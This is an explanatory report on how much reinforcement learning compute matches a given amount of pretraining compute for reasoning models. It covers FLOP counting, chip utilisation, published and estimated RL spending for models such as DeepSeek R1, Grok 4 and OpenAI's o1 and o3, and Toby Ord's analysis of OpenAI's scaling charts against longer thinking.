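# How much reinforcement learning compute is worth how much pretraining compute? Estimates for reasoning models

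## What does it mean to exchange one kind of training compute for another?

Developers train large language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Then, usually after briefly training the model to imitate worked examples, developers apply reinforcement learning (RL), which makes successful attempts more likely, on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Both stages use compute, the arithmetic that chips perform during training, and using more in either stage generally gives a better model. An exchange rate between them is the increase in RL compute that brings the same improvement as a given increase in pretraining compute.

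The exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute began to matter in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, with a chart showing that accuracy rose steadily as RL compute grew. If ten times more RL compute improves a model about as much as ten times more pretraining compute, developers have a second, equally good way to improve models. If it improves the model much less, RL becomes an expensive way to make progress once it is no longer a small part of the training cost.

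### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The count is simple for pretraining, which produces the base model. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* gives the standard approximation. A model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about 2N FLOP per token to make its prediction and about 4N to work out how the parameters should change, so training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

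In RL, the base model receives a problem and generates several complete attempts, called rollouts, instead of reading finished text. A program then scores each rollout. Under GRPO, which Wolfe describes as the most common algorithm in publicly disclosed work, training compares each rollout's score with its group's average and adjusts the parameters to make better-than-average rollouts more probable. The scores can be very sparse. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), small models trained on chess puzzles earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The number of rollouts is large even in academic work. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used 16 rollouts for each of 512 problems at each of 200 training steps, about 1.6 million in all, each up to 16,384 tokens long.

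Most of a rollout is typically chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning can make good use of very long chains, but longer chains use more inference compute each time somebody asks a question. Training compute is used only once, so a gain that depends on longer chains is not equivalent to one that requires no extra inference compute.

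Comparing the two stages requires a measure that both affect. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, the average error in predicting unseen text, does not depend on the RL stage at all. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki lists the same weakness, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability but does not change prediction error. Researchers therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions scored by the percentage that a model answers correctly.

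### Why the axis is logarithmic

Each additional FLOP improves a model less than the last, but each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds roughly the same amount. Suppose a model gains 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase, or decade, of compute. If it scores 40% with 1 unit of compute, it needs 10 units to reach 50%, 100 to reach 60%, and 1,000 to reach 70%. This curve flattens almost at once on an ordinary axis, which makes it hard to read, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The line can be described by its slope, in points per decade.

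No benchmark can follow a straight line for ever, since scores stop at 100%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fit RL progress with an S-shaped curve that has three constants: a ceiling, a steepness, and the amount of compute at which the curve reaches its midpoint. The middle of such a curve is nearly straight, and Shen and colleagues use this to write a simpler local rule:

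score at compute C = score at a reference point + b × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where b is the slope.

The pretraining law is a power law for loss, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same fraction. Researchers obtain it by training many separate models of different sizes, whereas the RL curve typically follows a single starting model through a training run. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes the RL curve's main use as predicting the end of a run from its early part so that developers can choose between training methods, which is a more modest use than the pretraining law allows. Comparing the two slopes requires first converting pretraining gains from loss into benchmark points.

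### The proportional exchange rate

Let a benchmark score rise by b_pt points per decade of pretraining compute and by b_RL points per decade of RL compute. Multiplying pretraining by k adds b_pt × log₁₀ k points. Multiplying RL by m adds b_RL × log₁₀ m. Setting the two gains equal and solving for m gives the proportional exchange rate:

m = k^(b_pt / b_RL)

The ratio of the slopes sits in the exponent, so modest differences in slope turn into enormous differences in compute.

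| Pretraining slope ÷ RL slope | RL increase that matches 2x pretraining | … that matches 10x | … that matches 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 10x | 100x |
| 2 | 4x | 100x | 10,000x |
| 3 | 8x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

The last column has attracted the most attention because a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is conventionally treated as "one GPT level". According to Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025, estimates that RL compute would need to increase a millionfold to match such a step, which amounts to a slope ratio of three.

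Because the ratio of the slopes is an exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated multiple. If the ratio is 2.5 instead of 3, the increase in one kind of compute that matches a 100x increase in the other falls from a million-fold to a hundred-thousand-fold. An analyst who reads two slopes off published charts can easily get the ratio wrong by that much, which is a reason to quote the ratio rather than the multiple.

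### The marginal exchange rate

A developer deciding where to put the next block of chips needs another number. The marginal exchange rate is the gain from one more FLOP of RL divided by the gain from one more FLOP of pretraining, at current spending. On a logarithmic curve the gain from one more FLOP is proportional to the slope divided by the compute already spent, so

marginal rate = (b_RL / b_pt) × (pretraining compute / RL compute)

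Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points for pretraining and 10 for RL, which is the unfavourable ratio of three. A developer has used 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL. Using nine more units on RL would raise its total from 1 to 10 and add 10 points. Using them on pretraining would raise its total from 100 to 109 and add about 1.1 points. The developer would therefore gain about nine times as much from RL, even though matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase in RL.

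Now suppose the developer has already spent 100 units on each stage. Nine more units of RL add about 0.4 points, while nine more of pretraining still add 1.1. RL adds less than before because it no longer starts from a small base; the slopes and the proportional rate are unchanged. The formula gives a marginal rate of about 33 when RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, 3.3 at 10%, and one third when the two are equal. The rate is 1 when RL compute is a third of pretraining compute, which is also the best division of a fixed budget if the gains from the two stages add up.

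Ord makes the same point using total cost. In his illustration, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Much of the disagreement over whether RL "scales well" comes from people having different rates in mind. People impressed by how much reasoning models improved for little money are describing the marginal rate at a small base, while those worried about the next several tenfold increases are describing the proportional rate.

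### A handicap that stays the same and one that grows

RL can be inefficient in two ways that can't be distinguished at a single point on the curve. In the first, RL is less effective than pretraining by the same factor at every scale. If a FLOP of RL is always a tenth as effective as a FLOP of pretraining, the RL curve is the pretraining curve shifted right by a factor of ten. A developer then needs ten times as much RL compute to reach a given gain, but matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining still takes a hundredfold increase in RL. On the straight part of the curve, this shift lowers every score by the same number of points and doesn't change either exchange rate.

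If RL has a shallower slope, the exchange rate worsens as compute grows. Suppose RL gains half as many points as pretraining per tenfold increase in compute. Matching a 10x increase in pretraining then takes a 100x increase in RL compute, matching 100x takes 10,000x, and matching 1,000x takes 1,000,000x. These increases are 10, 100 and 1,000 times as large as a one-for-one exchange would require. Better engineering or more chips can make up for a constant gap, but a growing gap eventually exceeds any budget.

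Evidence that RL is less efficient than pretraining is easily mistaken for evidence that it scales worse. Ord notes that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information to learn from per FLOP as next-token prediction does, and he finds this consistent with poor scaling. But a constant ten-thousandfold deficit would shift the scaling curve by four orders of magnitude in compute without changing its slope. The slope would flatten only if the deficit widened as RL grew. That could happen if rollouts become longer, because a longer rollout uses more compute and may still earn only one reward, but this would need separate evidence.

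The S-shaped law of Khatri and colleagues has a separate constant for each of these possibilities. The midpoint measures the shift, the steepness governs the slope, and the ceiling is a score that no amount of RL compute will exceed. They also found that training methods that look better at small compute can be worse when extrapolated to large compute, so a comparison at one budget doesn't show which curve will be higher at a hundred times that budget.

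### What the answer depends on

Each slope is specific to a benchmark. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models' mathematics scores rose, but on many tests outside mathematics one model's score rose while the other's fell. Where RL lowers a score, no amount of that same training will match a gain from pretraining, so there is no exchange rate. The slope also depends on the score at which it is measured. On a plain S-curve running from 0 to 100%, the slope at a score of 90% is only about a third of the slope at 50%. Both slopes should therefore be measured on the same test at about the same score, so that this distortion cancels.

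The scoring rule can change the result even on a single test. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In the chess experiments, pass@1 kept rising with more RL, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell, so extra pretraining was often the better use of compute by that measure. Meta's launch post *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows both measures rising steadily with RL, but on the problems used in training.

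The estimate also depends heavily on how much inference the comparison allows. Ord compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its likely descendant, which did. RL gave a notable boost when chains of thought were the same length, but a much bigger part of the improvement came from making them about 30 times longer. An analyst would therefore credit RL with only the smaller gain if length is held fixed, but with the whole gain if length can grow, even though users must keep paying for the extra inference.

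The exchange rate depends on the starting point for both kinds of compute. RL compute starts at zero, which has no logarithm, so the number of factors of ten by which a developer has scaled it depends on the first checkpoint someone chooses to plot. Shen and colleagues also found that the RL slope became steeper with more pretraining. If that holds for large models, b_RL is not a constant, and extra pretraining both improves performance directly and raises the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

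Meta plots RL compute in training steps. If every step uses the same number of FLOP, converting steps to FLOP only shifts the curve. But if rollouts double in length during a tenfold increase in steps, the model generates 20 times as many tokens, and a gain of 10 points per decade of steps becomes about 7.7 points per decade of tokens. If a FLOP of RL cost twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining at every scale, the proportional rate would be the same in dollars as in FLOP, but the marginal rate per dollar would be half the marginal rate per FLOP.

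No laboratory has published an exchange rate of either kind. Meta comes close to supplying the data needed to calculate one, since it reports pretraining efficiency in FLOP and RL progress in steps, but it offers no conversion between them. OpenAI has released the prediction errors of its base models without the compute used to train them, and Ord observes that it removed the absolute numbers from the o1 chart. Kaplan acknowledges that laboratories rarely share even loss data. Every estimate of the exchange rate is therefore inferred from charts that companies published for other purposes or from experiments on far smaller models.

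## How is reinforcement learning compute counted, and how much has been spent?

RL compute is harder to count than pretraining compute because the model generates its own training text, other programs or models score that text, and the chips are idle part of the time.

### Operations per token

Pretraining uses 6N FLOP per token, with 2N for the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and 4N for the backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters.

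RL processes each rollout token at least twice. The model writes the token (2N) and later trains on it (6N). Some methods also run a frozen earlier copy of the model over the same text (2N) and penalise the model for drifting too far from that copy. In their appendix on FLOP counting, Shen and colleagues add these up to 10N per rollout token, or 8N without the frozen copy. An RL token costs between 1.3 and 1.7 times as much arithmetic as a pretraining token, and the whole stage costs

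RL compute = 10 × N × problems × rollouts per problem × tokens per rollout

with 8 in place of 10 if there is no frozen copy. A problem counts again each time the model returns to it. The tokens include the problem's own text, which the formula charges to every rollout.

Pretraining the previous section's 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model then attempts 1 million problems 16 times each during reinforcement learning, in rollouts of 10,000 tokens, it generates 160 billion tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, this takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of pretraining. Also running a frozen copy of the model raises the total to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

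For RL to use as many FLOP as pretraining, the model would have to generate 7.5 trillion tokens, or 750 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. At 16 rollouts per problem, that is 47 million problems. A developer with only the 48,000 mathematics problems that Cheng and colleagues used would have to go through the set almost a thousand times. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, about a hundred passes would be enough, but the model would receive a tenth as many rewards for the same compute.

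These formulas leave out the compute used for checking, which is close to zero when a program compares final answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) adds a term for a learned checker, a separate model that reads each rollout and scores its reasoning. Wilhelm and Kao trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems, using either simple rules or a 7-billion-parameter checker as the judge. Weight updates took about 72% of the compute in the best runs with simple rules and about 44% in the best runs with the checker.

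Most of that difference comes from the checker's size. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 7-billion-parameter checker uses more than twice as much compute to read a rollout as a 3-billion-parameter model uses to write it. By Wilhelm and Kao's formulas, the checker uses roughly 40% of the total compute, which a count of only the trained model's compute would leave out.

### Operations and chip time

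Developers pay for chips by the hour, but a chip never performs as many operations as its specification allows. The fraction it performs for the model is its utilisation. Pretraining text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In a rollout, each token depends on the ones before it, so for each new token the chip has to fetch the parameters and a stored record of the earlier text from memory, and it does little arithmetic per fetch.

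*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report from the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, describes two more causes of idle time. Some rollouts finish long before others, and chips wait while the system sends them the updated model.

Estimates of the resulting gap vary a lot. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At the middles of these ranges, RL would get two to seven times fewer FLOP than pretraining from the same chip time. The utilisation figures are assumptions in a cost model, not measurements.

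Token prices also give a rough guide to how many FLOP a chip performs in RL. AI companies commonly charge about five times as much for a token their model writes as for one it reads. Reading a prompt uses a chip much as pretraining does, so if prices follow chip time, writing takes about five times as long per FLOP. On this basis, outside estimates put RL at about a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining for the same chip time.

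That probably overstates the gap, because writing accounts for only 2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter. If writing is five times slower per FLOP than pretraining and updating runs at pretraining speed, a rollout token takes 2 × 5 + 6 = 16 units of time instead of 8, so RL gets half as many FLOP from the same chip time. For a fivefold gap, writing would have to be about 17 times slower, or the chips would have to sit idle for much of the run.

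A small RL run may use only a tiny fraction of its chips' capacity. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 RL steps on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s. Each step used 256 puzzles and 8 rollouts per puzzle, of at most 3,072 tokens each. Even if every rollout had reached that limit, the run would have needed only about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1% of what the chips could have done in that time. A model this small can't make full use of a large chip, so the figure is no guide to frontier models. Shen and colleagues measured compute in FLOP to keep such hardware effects out of the comparison.

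A constant gap in utilisation between RL and pretraining does not change the proportional exchange rate, but the gap may widen when RL grows through longer rollouts. Longer rollouts need more memory while the model generates them, so a chip can work on fewer at a time. The exchange rate in chip-hours, which developers pay for, could therefore get worse even if the rate in FLOP stayed the same.

### Costs outside the FLOP count

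When a model practises writing software or using a website, another computer has to run the software or serve the website. Most of these environments run on ordinary servers without AI chips, according to Patel and AJ, and a slow environment leaves the expensive AI chips idle.

Creating training problems also costs money. Patel and AJ describe laboratories recruiting people with doctorates to write questions and scoring guides. They also point out that Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one RL stage. That set was more expensive than its size suggests, because each question had to be new to the model and hard but still solvable, and finding such questions takes a lot of extra model use.

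The choice of unit can substantially change a comparison of training runs, as one small project shows. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information and writes research reports. Training it cost about $1,700, including $180 for calls to paid services and 750 chip-hours of RL, while training an earlier agent, DR Tulu, cost more than $30,000. DR Tulu cost about 17 times as much and used about 13 times as many RL chip-hours, but only 6.8 times as many rollouts. Chip-hours depended partly on how quickly search results came back.

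Published figures usually cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. RL may need more of this preparatory work than pretraining, since developers have to find out which problems and scoring methods work, but nobody has published a breakdown that would show whether it does.

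### What developers have spent

Developers of open models have published the most detail about their RL runs. For closed models, the public record consists of ratios.

| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% | Published steps and rollouts, guessed rollout length |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 chip-hours, about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% | Published chip-hours, assumed utilisation |
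| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | 101,000 chip-hours | about 4% of chip time | DeepSeek's own figure, from a third-party copy |
| o1 (OpenAI) | unknown | unknown | None; analysts use R1 as a stand-in |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 10 times o1 | unknown | Epoch AI's reading of an OpenAI chart |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | over 10 times earlier runs | about equal | xAI's claim, unit unclear |

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides the best check on outside estimates because it published its own figures after analysts had made theirs. It trained R1-Zero, a version of its R1 reasoning model, by applying RL directly to its base model, V3. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, from early 2025, Ege Erdil read two figures for R1-Zero from DeepSeek's charts, about 8,000 training steps and an average rollout of 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek had not given the number of rollouts per step, so he assumed 1,024 questions with 64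 rollouts each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project.

Multiplying those figures gives about 2 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and Erdil assumed 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. The result was about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of V3's pretraining compute.

His 8 has different components from the 8 of Shen and colleagues. He counted 4 for generating text, because V3's design means that generating long texts takes unusually large amounts of compute, and 4 for the backward pass. He did not count a separate forward pass for the update, which would have brought the total to 10. He named the borrowed number of questions as his largest uncertainty.

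In a *Nature* article later in 2025, DeepSeek said training R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, according to the CTV News story *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. A third-party summary page, *DeepSeek R1*, reproduces the breakdown: 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself.

At their fastest, lowest-precision setting, H800 chips could perform at most about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours, so Erdil's higher estimate must have been too high. At the 1–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, R1-Zero used between 5 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 0.2% to 3% of V3's pretraining compute. By chip time, the share is about 4%, since V3 took around 2.7 million chip-hours.

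The figures for the Microsoft and Nvidia models come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025). For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch multiplies 90 steps by 64 problems, 8 rollouts and a guessed 10,000 tokens, and counts 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Counting 8 FLOP instead would raise the estimate by only a third. Both models were first trained to imitate the written reasoning of stronger models (DeepSeek's R1 for Nvidia's, OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft's), so the small amount of RL compute they used doesn't show how much they would have needed without that help.

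For o1 and o3, Epoch relies on a chart from OpenAI's o3 announcement, in which o3 has ten times o1's compute. Epoch interprets this as RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about 1/10,000 of o3's compute yet scored around 25% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A model with so little total training could hardly have done that. The inference is good, but the chart gives only a ratio. To estimate o1's RL compute in absolute terms, Epoch used R1 as a stand-in because the two had similar benchmark scores, while acknowledging that their sizes and training efficiency probably differed.

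Epoch also quotes a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough at the time to get huge gains, and that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

From these clues Epoch argued that growth in RL compute would soon have to slow. OpenAI had increased its RL compute tenfold in about four months, while the total compute of the largest training runs, already above 10²⁶ FLOP, was growing about fourfold a year. At OpenAI's pace, RL compute starting at 6 × 10²³ FLOP would catch up with that total in about 11 months. Starting from a tenth of that, which is closer to what R1's chip-hours allow, it would take about 16 months, so the error in the R1 estimate does little to weaken the argument. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the total,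 and a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

Epoch was less sure that progress would slow as well, since better data or algorithms might have produced much of the improvement so far.

In June 2025, Patel and AJ described RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced that the company had run RL "at pretraining scale" on its 200,000-chip cluster, using over ten times more compute than before. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, in The Information, puts the figure at ten times Grok 3's RL compute. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a summary of a talk show, describes spending on pretraining and RL as equal and calls this an industry first.

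xAI's announcement leaves the unit open. It mentions a sixfold gain in the efficiency of training without making clear whether the comparison with pretraining takes that into account. If the two stages took equal chip time, the price-based estimate would put Grok 4's RL at about a fifth of its pretraining FLOP, while the calculation with fast updates would put it at about half. A similar outside figure for GPT-5, about four FLOP of pretraining for each FLOP of RL, starts from the assumption of equal chip time, so it is no evidence of what OpenAI actually spent.

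Grok 4's RL cost far more than R1's on any of these readings. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports an Epoch AI estimate for all of Grok 4's training. If half of that went to RL, the RL would have cost about $245 million, roughly 800 times what DeepSeek reported for R1.

The firmest spending figures of 2026 come from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January. Their filings report a year's total spending on research and development compute, $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, but don't list RL separately. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's total and 12.3% of Z.ai's, or about $32 million and $27 million. Excluding video models lowers MiniMax's figure for final training runs to about $17 million. These amounts include pretraining, so they are upper limits on what the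 two companies spent on RL for their released models, and the estimates have wide error bars.

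## What do OpenAI's published plots say about reinforcement learning against longer thinking?

Ord's estimate of the exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute, the best known, starts from two charts that OpenAI released with its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. The charts show how scores rose with RL compute and, for o1, with inference compute (thinking time), but neither includes pretraining compute. Ord first used them to estimate how much extra RL is worth a given amount of extra thinking, then converted thinking into pretraining.

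### Two charts and their slopes

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, has two side-by-side plots of pass@1 accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. Accuracy rises with RL compute in the left plot and with thinking time in the right one. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord read scores off both plots and judged that each compute axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100. A hundredfold increase in RL compute took o1 from about 33% to about 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took it from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Ord's Oxford preprint from November includes another version of the chart, on which OpenAI printed relative amounts of compute. The labels confirm the hundredfold range but don't show how many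 FLOP o1's RL used.

OpenAI showed the other chart in April 2025, in its launch video for o3. It uses a different version of AIME and follows o1's training over a 1,000-fold increase in compute and o3's over a further tenfold increase. Scores rise from about 26% to 88%, an average of 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The presenters didn't explain the horizontal axis, which Epoch AI takes to be RL compute.

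| Chart | What increased | AIME score | Points per decade | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, right-hand plot | Inference, 100x | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100x |
| o1, left-hand plot | RL, 100x | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | about 4,300x |
| o3 | RL, 10,000x | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | about 7,400x |

The last column shows the 60-point climb divided by each slope, which is 3.6 decades of RL on the o1 chart and 3.9 on the o3 chart. Ord rounds these up to four decades, or 10,000x. By his rule, RL needs twice as many decades as inference for the same gain, so 10x as much RL is worth about 3x as much thinking, and 10,000x as much RL is worth 100x as much thinking. The unrounded slopes give 1.8 to 1.9 decades of RL for each decade of inference.

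Straight lines may distort the comparison a little, because the left-hand o1 plot covers only the middle scores, where an S-shaped curve is steepest. Alternatively, one can assume a plain S-curve from 0 to 100% and measure progress by the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which rises evenly along such a curve. On that measure, climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 11,000x as much compute on the o1 chart and about 4,500x on the o3 chart. Ord's 10,000x is near the top of the range his readings support. The ratio of decades (factors of ten) stays between 1.8 and 2.0 under either method.

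Small errors in reading the plots have a larger effect. If the left-hand o1 plot really ran from 31% to 68%, two points wider at each end, the climb would need about 1,800x as much compute. If it ran from 35% to 64%, two points narrower at each end, the climb would need about 14,000x. The ratio of decades would vary only between 1.6 and 2.1.

It is also unclear whether the two o1 plots describe the same model under the same conditions. A fully trained o1, allowed to think for as long as is useful, should be the rightmost point in both, but the RL plot ends at about 66% and the inference plot at about 80%. The same post reports 74% for o1 on the 2024 exams with one attempt per problem. OpenAI didn't publish how long the model thought at each point in the RL plot, or which stage of training the inference plot used. The RL plot's slope could still be about right if thinking time was fixed at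 a shorter length throughout, but if thinking time grew with RL compute, part of the rise came from longer thinking.

The two-to-one rule also applies only to inference used for a longer chain of thought. OpenAI reports that taking a majority vote among 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and that choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. These gains are only 5 or 6 points per tenfold increase in inference, partly because scores rise more slowly near the top of the scale. After correcting for that with the S-curve, voting among ten times as many answers is still worth less than half as much as a tenfold increase in RL, and choosing among ten times as many with the scoring function is worth about 70% as much.

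### Why the slope might be shallow

Rollouts may have lengthened during training. In DeepSeek's charts of R1-Zero, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If compute per step grows in the same way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If scores rise by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps, they then rise half as much for each tenfold increase in compute as they would with rollouts of constant length.

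This would explain a shallow RL slope without any decline in how much a model learns from each rollout. It applies to o1 only if OpenAI's rollouts lengthened in the same way, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether they did. A developer could address the problem by capping the length of rollouts, but the model would then get no practice with longer chains of thought, which produced most of the improvement in the early reasoning models.

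### Checking the rule against token counts

If ten times as much RL raises scores about as much as three times as much thinking, a model with ten times the RL should reach the same score with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* describes an extra order of magnitude of training compute for o3. OpenAI also published curves of score against tokens for o1 and o3. Ord measured the distance between the curves and found that o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens.

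On a line that gains 30 points per tenfold increase in inference, a threefold saving is worth about 14 points, close to the 15.5 points per tenfold increase on the o3 chart. This check uses different data from the RL charts and holds thinking time fixed, so the agreement is some evidence. If the line is similar on the test that Ord used, longer thinking can't have contributed much to the gains on the RL charts.

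The comparison treats RL compute as the only difference between o1 and o3. But OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools, and may have improved the training problems, the algorithm or the base model. Any of these changes could reduce the tokens needed without using more RL compute. If any did, the return to RL compute is lower than the comparison suggests, and the true rate is worse than two to one.

Ord makes the same comparison for o3 and GPT-5. He finds that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, which tests fixing bugs in real software, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, which reports that GPT-5 outperformed o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens, meaning that o3 used two to five times as many.

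According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 69.1% for o3, and used 22% fewer output tokens. Ord compares token counts at equal scores, so the 22% figure understates the gap he measures. The results fit a threefold gap if scores in this range rise by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

The GPT-5 comparison is nevertheless weak evidence for the rule, because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL compute GPT-5 received. Ord writes only that a further tenfold increase would fit the pattern. If the increase was threefold, the threefold token saving would imply that scaling up RL is worth about as much as scaling up inference by the same factor. If it was a hundredfold, RL compute would have to grow about 10,000-fold to match a tenfold increase in inference. The saving is compatible with any of these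 increases, so the comparison could not have contradicted the rule.

Ord also argues that other leading labs probably don't get notably better returns, since their base models and reasoning models are about as good as OpenAI's. This too depends on unpublished numbers, because a competitor might have reached the same scores with a tenth of OpenAI's RL compute or ten times as much.

### Epoch AI's doubts about the RL slope

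Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that scaling inference often seems more efficient than scaling RL on tasks that a model can already solve with enough thinking, but doubts the size of the gap. The x-axis numbers are missing, the slopes come from a few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The reply recommends treating the 10,000x figure "with a grain of salt".

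The labelled version of the o1 chart resolves the complaint about the axis, but not the other two. The o3 chart covers a wider range of compute, but it joins two models on one line and shows only one company's results on one benchmark. Ord says that, to his knowledge, OpenAI has published no RL training curve for any other benchmark.

Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had not yet tuned its RL methods for efficiency. RL was a small fraction of the cost of training o1 and o3, so wasted compute mattered little. Developers have probably improved their methods since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks, and an open study found that one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. If better methods doubled OpenAI's slope, RL would gain about as much from each tenfold increase in compute as inference does, and the 10,000x would fall to about 100x.

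This is a reason to doubt that the old slope still holds, but it doesn't change Ord's reading of the old charts. The charts show little sign of rapid improvement. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and the average slope with o3 included is slightly lower than the slope for o1 alone. Rapid improvement is still possible, though, because o3's scores approach 90%, where gains on any test shrink. Epoch AI adds that much of the effort since o3 has gone into applying RL to areas beyond mathematics and coding. An AIME curve wouldn't show the results of that work.

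### Where the gains in the first reasoning models came from

OpenAI's charts compare small amounts of RL with larger amounts. Ord's comparison of Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead shows the effect of adding RL to a model that had none. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had collected both models' scores and the number of tokens they wrote.

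For each benchmark, the method plots score against output tokens, with the tokens on a logarithmic scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets form nearly a straight line. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a single point slightly below that line, at a low token count. The vertical distance from the point to the line is the gain from RL at equal length. The rise in score along the line from there to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score is the gain from longer chains of thought.

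| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (an imitation of AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The chains of thought on MATH level 5 grew about 30 times longer. On the imitation AIME, the line rises 30 points per tenfold increase, the same slope as in OpenAI's inference plot, so a 45-point rise again corresponds to a factor of roughly 30. Ord finds a similar slope among OpenAI's reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. He notes that other combinations of model and test level off below 80% or climb more slowly.

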